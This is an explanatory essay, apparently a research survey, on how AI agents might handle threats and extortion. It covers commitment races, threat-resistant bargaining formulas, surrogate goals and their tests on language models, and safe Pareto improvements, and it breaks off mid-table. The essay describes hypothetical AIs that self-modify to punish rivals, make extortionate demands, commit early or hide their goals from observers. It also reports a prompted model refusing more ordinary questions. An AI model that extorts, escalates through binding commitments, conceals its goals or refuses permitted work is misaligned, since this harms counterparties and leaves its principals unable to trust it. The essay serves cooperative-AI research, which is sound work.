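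Calculations of this sort are hard for a system under pressure. Some current language models err by never giving in, and others by giving in to pointless threats. A policy of always refusing is easier to build and announce than a rate that varies with R and C. In the running example, each time deterrence fails and the threat is carried out, Bob also loses only 15 more than he would under the best alternative that still deters.

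### Commitment races

An agent built to refuse threats is committed to refusing, but threateners can make commitments too. If, before learning that Bob's agent never pays, Alice commits to punishing anyone who refuses, the agent will still refuse, Alice will punish Bob, and he will lose 100. Each side would rather commit first and have the other adapt, so each has a reason to commit quickly.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could go wrong among agents that choose purely by expected consequences and disregard how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would be too great. Among them, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. In a game of Chicken, for example,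 the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it before noticing that the other has done so, they crash.

Whether an agent is first in this sense depends more on what it knew when it committed than on when it committed. An agent that has learned of its rival's commitment has to take it into account, so agents in a commitment race have a reason to avoid learning about each other just when that information would prevent a disaster.

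DiGiovanni's research agenda gives an example in which two AIs are dividing a contested resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. If it takes time for each to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. This can happen even if neither AI is malicious or wants a fight.

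Another of Kokotajlo's examples is directly relevant to a design mandate. Two AIs think about commitment races for a while, then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division, but in many cases they give different answers. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later the AIs meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

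A rule requiring every agent to refuse threats could therefore cause conflict unless it also defined a threat, which is the baseline problem again. An agent that mistook a price rise for extortion would turn down an ordinary deal, and one also built to punish extortion would attack its supplier. The enforcer would have to settle the definition before developers built their agents, whereas a court applying a ban can settle it case by case.

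One objection is that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early is pressure to commit before thinking, so an agent may be much less wise when it commits than it later becomes. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI can make a lifelong commitment by altering its code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human. Concern for reputation may also restrain them less if a single threat can be devastating. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily couldn't commit herself to doing it.

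Under probabilistic refusal, by contrast, an aggressor gains nothing by committing early. A proposer who offers 4 out of 10 gets a yes slightly less than five times in six, whether it committed to that offer a minute ago or a year ago. If everyone knew that all responders behaved like this, proposers would have no reason to race to commit first.

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that this solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents make fair demands and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness, or if the others choose their policies in response to agents that do. Defenders of refusal can't easily assume the second condition, because their own agent deliberately avoids adjusting its policy to others' commitments so that they can't exploit it. Other agents can reason the same way and commit to an unfair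 demand without considering its policy.

The first condition might hold if intelligent agents all came to reason about bargaining in the same way. DiGiovanni doubts that they will, because the best way to bargain, unlike the best way to solve an engineering problem, depends on who else is involved. Agents that learned to bargain with different counterparts could have developed habits that worked well in those settings but clash when the agents meet. Even agents that share an ideal theory of rational choice may approximate it differently or attend to different evidence about each other.

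The same essay examines Yudkowsky's suggestion that two sides who disagree about fairness should move through a series of offers, each slightly worse for both, until they agree. In its example, a well-meaning AI called Friendly faces a hostile one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a damaging fight. It refuses to take part in the procedure because making fights less damaging would embolden Friendly to demand more. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure.

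Other attempted solutions have had similar problems. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could escape a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might work for the narrower purpose of stopping a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) describes agents that reconsider an early commitment when they discover a possibility they had never thought of. DiGiovanni accepts that this would help an agent that had overlooked a fair way to divide the resource. It wouldn't help with the two demands for 60%, because both AIs may know that they could split the resource evenly and still hope to get more.

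An enforcer might do better to slow the race down by requiring a waiting period before any commitment became binding. During that period, agents could see each other's commitments and withdraw their own. The two AIs would then discover that their demands added up to 120% in time to change them. But a waiting period can start a new contest over who withdraws first, and it does nothing about agents that commit in secret or outside the enforcer's reach.

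None of this shows how often such collisions would happen. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, since more counterparts would accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. They worry because of how much harm the exceptions could cause if they involve very powerful agents.

### Bargaining rules that give no credit for the power to destroy

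An agent can use a concession rate to respond to threats as they arrive. Agents could also agree in advance on a formula for dividing the gains from cooperation, and the choice of formula affects whether an agent benefits from acquiring the means to hurt others.

The CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive, is a formula that does reward such means. It works as if each player first chose a fallback plan to carry out if talks failed. The two then do whatever maximises their total payoff and split the improvement over the fallback equally. Players who know this will choose fallbacks that hurt the other side, because each player's final payoff depends on how far ahead of the other they would be if talks failed.

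Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 utility each. Neither can hurt the other, so the CoCo value leaves them at 10 each. Then Alice acquires a button that destroys 20 of Bob's utility without reducing her own. Her best fallback is to press it, which would leave her with 10 and Bob with −10, a total of zero. If she doesn't press it, the total is 20. The CoCo value gives each of them half of that improvement, so Alice ends up with 20 and Bob with 0, even though she never presses the button.

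*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, makes the same point with a dollar example. If a player gains an option that she doesn't care about but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500 for not using it. Agents that divided their gains by this formula would therefore always have an incentive to invent nastier weapons, purely for their effect on negotiations.

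The CoCo value is the only formula that satisfies a certain list of reasonable-looking conditions, so avoiding this result means giving up one of them. Diffractor thinks the problem is the condition that having more options should never reduce a player's share. This condition is doubtful in the game of Chicken. Other drivers will make way for a car that never had a steering wheel, through no fault of its driver. If the car has a steering wheel, they will insist that she swerve some of the time, so the extra option reduces her share. Similarly, Bob might pay a great deal to someone who, through no choice of their own, was bound to hurt him, but be unwilling to pay someone who could choose not to.

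Diffractor's first alternative allows only fallbacks that each player would want to carry out if talks failed. If pressing the button left Alice even slightly worse off, she wouldn't press it, so pressing it wouldn't be an allowed fallback. But many games have several allowed fallbacks, and the post has no principled way to choose among them. A reader also objected that players would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. Alice could, for example, build an agent that enjoyed pressing the button.

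Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, which stands for random-order surplus extraction. For two players, it starts by asking how much each could extract from the other by moving first. Suppose Alice moves first and expects Bob to respond in whatever way is best for him. She can offer to pay him just enough to do what maximises their total instead. What she can extract is therefore

(the largest total Bob's response could produce) − (the most Bob could get for himself),

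for whichever of her moves makes this difference largest. The same calculation with Bob moving first gives the amount that he could extract. The ROSE value then gives each player half of the largest possible total, plus half of the difference between what that player could extract and what the other could.

Before Alice has the button, the total is 20 and Bob can get 10 for himself, so she can extract the other 10. By the same reasoning, Bob can extract 10 from her, and each ends up with 10. If Alice has the button and presses it, the total falls to 0 and the most Bob can get falls to −10. Both fall by 20, so the difference is still 10. The button therefore gives her no extra leverage, and the ROSE value leaves them at 10 each.

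Diffractor admits that conditional threats still work. Suppose Alice rigs the button to go off only if Bob keeps his 10. If he hands the money over, the total is still 20 and he has 0. If he keeps it, he ends up with −10. The most he can get is now 0, so Alice can extract 20, while Bob can extract only 10 when he moves first. Alice's share under the formula rises to 10 + (20 − 10)/2 = 15, and Bob's falls to 5.

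That is still an improvement on the CoCo value. The ROSE shares would be the same if the rigged button destroyed 200 instead of 20, whereas under the CoCo value each extra unit of destructive power is worth half a unit to its owner. But the ROSE value removes only the reward for owning a weapon. It reduces the reward for conditional threats without removing it, and every threat that an enforcer would want to stop is conditional. Going further is difficult because a conditional threat has the same structure as a conditional payment. Both depend on what Bob does, and both make one of his options better for him relative to the others. A formula that ignored every conditional move would also ignore "I will pay you if you deliver", and therefore most trade.

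### Unyielding play in repeated games

Experiments on extortion mostly use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player can extort without stating a threat. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can choose a strategy that fixes the relationship between the two players' long-run scores. A comment on Yudkowsky's post explains that this relationship can be extortionate, so that the other player does best by always cooperating but still earns less than the extortioner.

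For example, with Yudkowsky's payoffs, mutual defection gives each player 2 a round. Suppose the extortioner makes sure that its gain above 2 is always three times the target's. If the target always cooperates, the extortioner has to defect in 2 rounds out of every 11 on average to keep that ratio. It then gets about 3.36 a round and the target about 2.45. If the target never cooperates, both get 2, so refusing lowers the target's payoff by about 0.45 a round and the extortioner's by about 1.36.

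In a 2014 experiment, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski matched people with computer programs, some of which played an extortionate strategy and others a generous one. The extortionate programs outscored the people they played against. But many participants refused to cooperate fully with them, which lowered their own scores and lowered the programs' scores even more, so the extortionate programs scored no higher than the generous ones. The participants hadn't committed in advance to refusing, and the programs couldn't learn from their refusals.

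In a 2023 mathematical study with no human players, Xingru Chen and Feng Fu examined extortioners that can learn. They identified a class of strategies, which they call unbending, that make an extortioner lose more the more unfair a share it tries to take. An extortioner that adjusts its strategy to raise its own score therefore ends up offering an even split. One unbending strategy is the well-known rule of repeating a move after a good result and switching after a bad one. An unbending player can still cooperate, much as Bob's agent can still accept some demands.

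These results support the claim that refusal can get a learning extortioner to relent, but the target is in a much better position in these games than in the running example. In the repeated game above, the extortioner loses three times as much from a refusal as the target does. When Bob's agent refuses Alice, Bob ends up 90 worse off than if it had paid, and Alice ends up only 12 worse off than if she had collected. A player in a repeated game can also refuse for a few rounds, see whether the extortioner relents, and cooperate again if it doesn't, but a target threatened with the destruction of nearly everything it values may get only one round.

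## Surrogate goals: redirecting threats to a harmless target

If Bob's agent is built to refuse threats, Bob still loses the full 100 whenever a threatener carries out the threat anyway. A surrogate goal leaves the agent as easy to extort as before, but it redirects Alice's threats to something Bob doesn't care about, so he isn't harmed if she carries one out.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses burning money as an example. Without a surrogate goal, Alice might threaten to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob unless he leaves the local market. This is a default threat, because it targets something Bob values. Suppose Bob has told his agent to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then make a surrogate threat to burn the $100 unless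 Bob leaves. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if she doesn't and carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's reputation is unharmed.

In the running example, carrying out a threat costs Alice 2, so she threatens to burn 2. Her expected gain stays at 5.2, while Bob's expected loss falls from 46 to 6. The only remaining waste is the 2 Alice burns when the agent refuses.

Bob could instead pay Alice to leave him alone, but he would have to guess how much to offer. She would turn down 4, because she expects 5.2 from the threat, while 20 would be twice what she was going to demand. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal spares Bob this guess. He doesn't need to know how strong Alice's position is, or whether she would have threatened him at all.

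According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. In Baumann's example, the agent comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. He doubts that people could deliberately change their own goals in this way, but suggests that outrage at the burning of a flag or a holy book might be an accidental case, where the object stands in for the success of the country or religion.

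### Conceding at the same rate

Alice will switch to surrogate threats only if they work as well as default threats. Bob's agent therefore needs what DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence, which means that for any demand, it concedes to a surrogate threat exactly as often as to an equally credible default threat. This property concerns only how the agent responds to threats, not its other goals, so Bob can get the benefit by changing the agent's bargaining policy alone. That helps if the agent's developer forbids changes to its values.

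Bob also has to keep conceding six times in ten, even though refusing no longer harms him. The temptation to concede less often affects every safe Pareto improvement, the wider class of bargaining changes that includes surrogate goals.

If Bob's agent responds to both kinds of threat in exactly the same way, Alice has no reason to prefer one to the other, so she might go on threatening Bob's property. One remedy is to make the agent slightly less willing to concede to default threats. If it concedes to them five times in ten instead of six, Alice expects to gain 4 from a default threat and 5.2 from a surrogate threat, so she switches. But some threateners may never notice the surrogate goal. When one of them makes a default threat, Bob expects to lose 55 instead of 46, because his agent refuses more often.

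The other remedy is to make surrogate threats cheaper. DiGiovanni defines a cost ratio, α, and the agent treats a surrogate threat like a default threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. If α is 1, the two threats cost Alice the same. If α is 2, she can get the effect of a default threat costing 2 by threatening to burn 1, and her expected gain rises from 5.2 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. The extra 0.4 gives her a reason to switch and compensates her for the risk that the surrogate threat won't work.

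That payment covers only a small risk. With α at 2, Alice does better by switching if she believes the agent will concede to the surrogate threat at least 56% of the time, compared with 60% for a default threat. Even if carrying out a surrogate threat cost her nothing, she would need to believe the agent would concede at least 52% of the time. Bob can't save her much because carrying out a default threat already costs her little. She won't switch at any cost ratio if she thinks the surrogate goal is probably a trick.

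### Getting the threatener to believe it

Alice chooses what to threaten based on what she believes the agent cares about. If she thinks its surrogate goal is a ruse, she threatens Bob's property. Baumann observes that this leaves Bob no worse off than without the surrogate goal, since the agent still cares about his property and responds to threats against it as before. This no longer holds if Bob has made the agent less willing to concede to those threats. Once the agent has adopted the surrogate goal, it also has an incentive to hide it, because Alice can't threaten something she doesn't know the agent cares about. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start.

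Observers usually judge what an agent values by watching what it does. For example, an agent that keeps avoiding death probably cares about surviving. But a good surrogate goal should have no effect on the agent's ordinary behaviour, so observers can't infer the goal from that behaviour. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) describes this as a conflict between being credible and not interfering with the agent's other goals. An agent could spend some of its resources pursuing the surrogate as proof, but this would leave fewer for its principal's goals. It may be better for AI developers to make the agent's goals open to inspection, if they can.

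The same essay points out that people often infer someone's goals from what is normal in the population. Someone in a fist fight assumes that a punch in the face will hurt their opponent because it hurts everyone. They wouldn't believe an opponent who claimed to dislike a light tap on the chest even more, so this surrogate goal would work only if most of the population adopted it.

This is one reason to prefer a mandate to voluntary adoption, though the essay doesn't discuss mandates. If the enforcer required every agent to treat burnt money in the same way, Alice could expect it of an agent she had never examined, provided she trusted the enforcer to check. The mandate would also have to cover whoever makes the final decision. If Bob can overrule his agent, Alice can threaten Bob directly, and he doesn't care whether she burns her money.

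Surrogate goals are harder to choose when one act would hurt several people. In Baumann's example, a threat to kill someone also threatens her relatives. If each relative has a different surrogate goal, the threatener may prefer the death threat because it puts pressure on the whole family at once. If people with different interests share a surrogate, a threat meant for one may harm the others too. Baumann proposes choosing surrogates that are as close to one another as the original goals are, so that a surrogate threat puts pressure on the same people as the default threat would have.

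Suppose Alice could poison a river that both Bob and Carol use, which would cost her 2. To redirect this threat, both of their agents would have to respond to a threat to burn a single sum of 2. If each agent insisted on a separate sum, the surrogate threat would cost her 4, and she would threaten to poison the river instead. Baumann doubts that agents would adopt such a scheme on their own, since each might gain by choosing a rarer surrogate that attracts fewer threats. An enforcer could impose one, but it would have to decide in advance which threats count as joint.

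### Keeping the surrogate harmless

An agent that hated burnt money in all circumstances would waste Bob's resources campaigning against performance artists who burn banknotes. To prevent this, Baumann suggests either choosing a surrogate that almost never happens, like the platinum sphere, or making the goal lie dormant until somebody makes a threat. The dormant version requires the agent to recognise threats and, in particular, to distinguish them from trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

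Burning money makes that task easier than it is under a ban or a refusal design. Bob's agent only has to notice when somebody proposes to burn their own money unless Bob does something, which hardly anyone would do in ordinary trade. It doesn't have to decide whether a boycott or a price rise is a threat, because it responds to those as it always did.

Working out how seriously to take the threat is harder. Alice's promise to burn 2 doesn't show what she could have done to Bob with the same 2. If she could have destroyed property worth 100, the agent should concede as often as it would to that threat, but if she has no means of hurting Bob, it should ignore her. An agent that overestimated how much harm people could do with their money would attract threats from strangers who could never have made a credible default threat, and Bob would lose more to extortion than before.

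The surrogate must also be separate from what Bob values. Preventing murder would be a poor surrogate goal for someone who wants to stay alive, since one death threat would target both goals. Even if the goals are separate, Alice might threaten both at once to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate that can be scaled up, with larger spheres mattering more, so that Alice can make a bigger threat without adding the original goal. Sums of money can be scaled up in the same way.

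Some harms are hard to imitate. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that a punch can end a fight by knocking an opponent out, but a tap on the chest can't credibly do the same. In a business example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Bob might respond to Alice's threat of negative advertising by preparing positive advertising, but he has no obvious equivalent if she threatens to burn money. In another of their examples, the default threat may draw in a third company that the surrogate threat wouldn't involve.

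The neutrality towards threateners that Baumann recommends is difficult to maintain as circumstances change. Better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap. The law also affects neutrality, because death threats are illegal and threats to make a sphere are not. Using burned money as the surrogate avoids the problem of changing costs, because burning 2 always costs 2, but the legal difference remains. Baumann suggests a rule that assigns a different surrogate to each set of circumstances, so that the surrogate is always about as vulnerable as the original goal.

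Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Once the agent cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect them with a second surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can exploit it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are, though he admits it isn't clear how to build this in. He thinks the problem disappears for agents that choose a whole policy in advance and stick to it. Such an agent can take threats against the spheres seriously because that is the best policy for its original goals, without caring about spheres.

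Baumann also considers a surrogate that is beneficial, not just harmless. Bob's agent might treat a donation by Alice to Bob's favourite charity as an attack on him. Alice would then threaten to donate, and Bob would benefit each time his agent refused. Baumann calls this variant particularly brittle. The agent would have to avoid preventing donations when it wasn't being threatened, and Bob would have even more reason to make it refuse threats.

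### When Alice knows her costs better than Bob does

In the running example, everyone knows that either threat would lower Alice's payoff by 2. In practice, she may know things about her payoffs that Bob's agent doesn't. Burning money might embarrass her in front of her investors, or she might have an accomplice who would enjoy wrecking Bob's warehouse. If the default threat would lower her payoff less, she will make it, however carefully Bob has designed the surrogate.

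Baumann's paper on private information extends his two-stage threat game to cover this. Let θ_O be Alice's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S her payoff from carrying out a threat against the surrogate. Both are usually negative, and only she knows them. Assuming that she believes in the surrogate goal, she threatens it when θ_S is larger than θ_O. If p is the probability that she ends up carrying out a threat, the surrogate improves Bob's expected payoff by

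p · T · P(θ_S > θ_O).

The improvement is the harm Bob would otherwise expect, multiplied by the chance that the surrogate deflects the threat. In the running example, p is 0.4 and T is 100. If deflection is certain, the improvement is 40, the full drop from 46 to 6.

Bob can raise the chance of deflection by making the surrogate more attractive to threateners, but this weakens his bargaining position. To measure the effect, Baumann supposes that Alice and Bob settle on a payment R by the Nash solution. If talks fail, Bob loses kT and Alice loses kC, where k is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how credible the threat is. (Baumann writes k as α, but it has nothing to do with DiGiovanni's cost ratio.) The product of gains that the Nash solution maximises is

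(kT − R)(kC + R),

and it is largest when R = k(T − C)/2. So for every unit by which carrying out the threat becomes cheaper for Alice, Bob pays k/2 more. When Alice switches to the surrogate, she does so because it is cheaper for her by θ_S − θ_O, and Bob's payment rises by k(θ_S − θ_O)/2. When she doesn't switch, it stays the same.

In Baumann's example, both payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The payoff for the original goal has an average of 0, and the payoff for the surrogate has an average of μ, so μ measures how much more attractive Bob has made the surrogate. (Setting the first average to 0 only fixes the scale.) His formulas give these results:

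| μ | Share of threats deflected | Bob's expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28k |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60k |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03k |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50k |

Bob loses something even when μ is 0. The surrogate is then no more attractive to Alice than the original goal on average, but she benefits from having the choice because she threatens the surrogate only when that happens to be easier for her. Each further increase in μ adds more to Bob's loss than the last and deflects fewer additional threats.

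Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mainly on T. Suppose p is 0.4 and T is 100, in the same units as the table. Raising μ from 0 to 2 then gains Bob about 17 in expected payoff and loses him at most 0.74. If T were 1, the same change would gain him only 0.17 and would usually not be worth making. Baumann likewise concludes that a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile at any μ, but that the case for one is stronger when the threatened harm is very large. The exact figures mean little, since he chose the distributions for convenience and says that the right fallback for the bargaining is debatable.

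*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) presents a companion model for the opposite case, in which Alice is unsure about the agent. She may have seen many people pay to protect their property and nobody pay to stop her burning banknotes. Let x be a goal's vulnerability to threats, which combines how much the agent cares about the goal with how easy it is to attack. If Alice's payoff rises in proportion to x, her decision depends only on her average estimate of x, so the extra uncertainty about the surrogate goal doesn't deter her from targeting it.

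A cautious threatener behaves differently. Baumann gives her a payoff of 1 − 1/x, so that threatening a goal the agent barely cares about is very bad for her, while a highly vulnerable goal is only slightly better than a fairly vulnerable one. Suppose the logarithm of her estimate is normally distributed, with mean m_O and variance v_O for the original goal and m_S and v_S for the surrogate. She threatens the surrogate only if

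m_S − v_S/2 > m_O − v_O/2.

If she knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly and v_S is 1, her median estimate for the surrogate has to be about 1.6 times as high. If v_S is 4, it has to be more than seven times as high, and Bob would have to give up a lot of bargaining power to achieve that. Baumann isn't sure the trade-off would be this steep in practice. If every agent shared the same surrogate, the problem would probably shrink over time, because threateners would learn how agents respond to it.

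### Adding a surrogate goal to a refusal design

Bob can use both kinds of resistance in the same agent, so that the surrogate goal can limit his loss if refusal fails to deter Alice. Suppose the agent concedes to one in ten threats, whether default or surrogate. Alice expects to lose 0.8 either way, so she has no reason to threaten it. If she miscalculates and threatens it anyway, Bob expects to lose 91 from a default threat, as before, but only 1 from a surrogate threat, because he loses only the 10 that his agent hands over a tenth of the time.

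However, the two designs can interfere with each other. A cost ratio of 2 halves what Alice loses when the agent refuses a surrogate threat, which raises her expected result from −0.8 to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. The agent was safe from default threats, but it is now worth threatening with a surrogate one. If Bob wants to give threateners an incentive to switch to surrogate threats, his agent has to refuse more often to keep them unprofitable.

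Surrogate goals don't work against every threatener. Someone who wants Bob to suffer gains nothing from threatening the surrogate goal instead. A gang that carries out threats to build a fearsome reputation may gain little from burning its own money. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before committing to refuse threats, so that if threateners punish the agent for that commitment, the punishment may also fall on the surrogate.

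### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. The default threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, which would cost ScamCo a stated amount. The surrogate threat is to burn that amount of ScamCo's own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

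The researchers asked each model what the target should do, 20 times per scenario, and counted how often it recommended giving in. With a perfect surrogate goal, the model would recommend giving in to the surrogate threat at the same rate as it originally did for the default threat. They measured the gap by squaring the difference between the two rates and averaging over scenarios. They also corrected for chance, because with only 20 answers each, two identical policies that give in half the time would typically appear to differ by about 16 percentage points.

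In preliminary trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which made concession equivalence trivial. Others, including strong ones, gave in to pointless threats as often as to default threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the text used to train language models contains few truly pointless threats, since people who threaten something strange usually have a reason to expect it to work. An agent that gives in to pointless threats is worse off than one with a surrogate goal, because anybody can extort it by threatening to waste money. The researchers added instructions to ignore harmless threats and give in to highly effective ones, so these instructions partly produced the "default" behaviour in the experiments.

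They then compared three main ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- **Prompting.** The model received an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt one against money burning, and labelled examples of surrogate threats, other threats and harmless statements.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on sample answers, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In the simplest version, they paired each surrogate threat with an answer that the model had given to the matching default threat.
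- **Three-step scaffolding.** A program sent the model three separate requests. The first asked whether the text contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the second asked the model to rewrite it as the default threat, and the third asked for a response to the rewritten text.

Using separate requests keeps any mention of surrogate goals out of the final decision. A model that knew it faced a surrogate threat might be less inclined to give in, since nobody would really get hurt. If the first two steps worked perfectly, the response would have to match the default. The researchers also tried training GPT-3.5 specifically for the rewriting step.

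Fine-tuning matched the default behaviour best, and three-step scaffolding was a close second. Prompting did much worse, and the order was the same across the models tested. The scaffolding result for GPT-3.5 is unreliable because the model often refused to rewrite threats, leaving usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5's own answers were better training material than answers from the more capable GPT-4.

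To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The burning would be accidental in 950 of them and intentional in the other 266. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not change the agent's behavior in any of these scenarios.

| Method | Match with responses to default threats | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
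|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Poor | A bit over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Scaffolding did well on this test because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question. Neither scaffolding nor fine-tuning noticeably changed responses to default threats, and models generally gave in to pointless threats no more often than before. Prompting changed how models responded to both kinds of threat. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. On this evidence, an enforcer that wanted agents to have surrogate goals would do better to require something like the scaffolding than to let developers add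 a paragraph to the agent's instructions.

But the paper appeared in April 2026 and tested models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models might follow the simple prompt more accurately or be harder to persuade to give in at all. The task was also easier than real bargaining, because every surrogate threat had an obvious default version and the agent could only give in or refuse.

The study also had no threatener. Oesterheld and colleagues state that Alice has to trust the agent's surrogate goal, but they measured only how the agent responds. Small errors could matter a great deal to her. A squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points, and it doesn't show whether the agent gives in too often or too rarely. Suppose Bob's agent concedes to surrogate threats 57% of the time instead of 60%. With equal costs, Alice's expected gain falls from 5.2 to about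 4.8, so she goes back to threatening Bob's property. Bob would have to set the cost ratio at a little over 1.7 for her to prefer surrogate threats again. The researchers propose that future studies directly measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

Published work since then has been mostly theory and plans. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models fail to suggest surrogate goals and similar devices where they would clearly help. DiGiovanni's anecdotal impression is that current models have mostly been poor at reasoning about them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists fine-tuning an AI to have a surrogate goal as one commitment ability that AI systems might develop. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) return to the general theory in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* and test their methods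 on randomly generated games, without language models.

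## Safe Pareto improvements: agreeing to replace costly conflict

With a surrogate goal, Bob changes his own agent and hopes that Alice will take notice. If both sides can make commitments, they can also agree to replace outcomes that hurt them both with less harmful ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would go to war over some territory. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would then avoid the harm of fighting.

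This is a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI: a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained before. In symbols, let p stand for the strategies that the parties would otherwise have used, f(p) for the changed strategies, and U_i for party i's payoff. The change is an SPI if

U_i(f(p)) ≥ U_i(p) for every party i and every p,

and at least one party does strictly better for at least one p.

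The change is "safe" because the condition holds for every p. An ordinary Pareto improvement makes everyone at least as well off as in one particular outcome, so the parties can recognise it only if they agree on what would have happened without it, and often they don't. In one version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 if they crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average. But a driver who expects the other to swerve expects to get 5, so if both expect this, both will turn down the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that asking the drivers what they expect is unlikely to help, since each has a reason to claim that they were going to drive straight.

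Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced SPIs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their model, principals send representatives to play a game for them and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play it. By default, each principal tells its representative the true payoffs. The principals can instead jointly instruct the representatives to play a restricted version of the game with made-up payoffs. A surrogate goal is the one-sided case, in which only one principal changes its instructions.

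### What the theory assumes about play

Comparing two games requires some assumptions about how agents play them. The theory of SPIs makes two, both weaker than a forecast of what the agents will do.

The first is that agents never use a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing one player's dominated actions can make some of another player's actions dominated, so the removal continues until no dominated actions are left.

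The second assumption is that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if their actions can be paired up so that each player's payoff v in one game becomes mv + b in the other, where m is positive. The numbers m and b may differ between players but not between outcomes. Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change a player's preferences, even among gambles, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is warmer. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), the assumption is that whatever outcome the agents reach in the first game, they reach a matching one in the second.

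Neither assumption determines which driver will swerve. But suppose a new game has the same structure as the old one, and each of its outcomes is at least as good for everyone as the matching old outcome. Then all the players can accept the new game, even if they disagree completely about how the old one would have gone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) contrasts this with a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each. The better option there depends on how they would have played.

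Real agents may not satisfy the second assumption. When guided only by a prompt, the language models tested on surrogate goals often responded differently to surrogate threats than to the matching default threats.

### Chicken played with tokens

A token game is one way to build a game with the same structure and better payoffs. The players each write an action on a piece of paper and reveal the papers at the same time. The papers have an effect only because the players committed beforehand to what they will do in the real game for each pair of papers.

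Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with the version of Chicken above, plus a third option for the second driver called Concede. If the second driver concedes, the first gets 8 and the second gets 0, whatever the first does. The second driver would always do better by swerving, so Concede is dominated, and by the first assumption the drivers play as if it didn't exist. But it gives the drivers a total of 8, and no other outcome gives them more than 6. They can commit to using Concede and share the extra through payments to each other. In the token game, each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5.

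| What the drivers write (first, second) | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | How they produce the token payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
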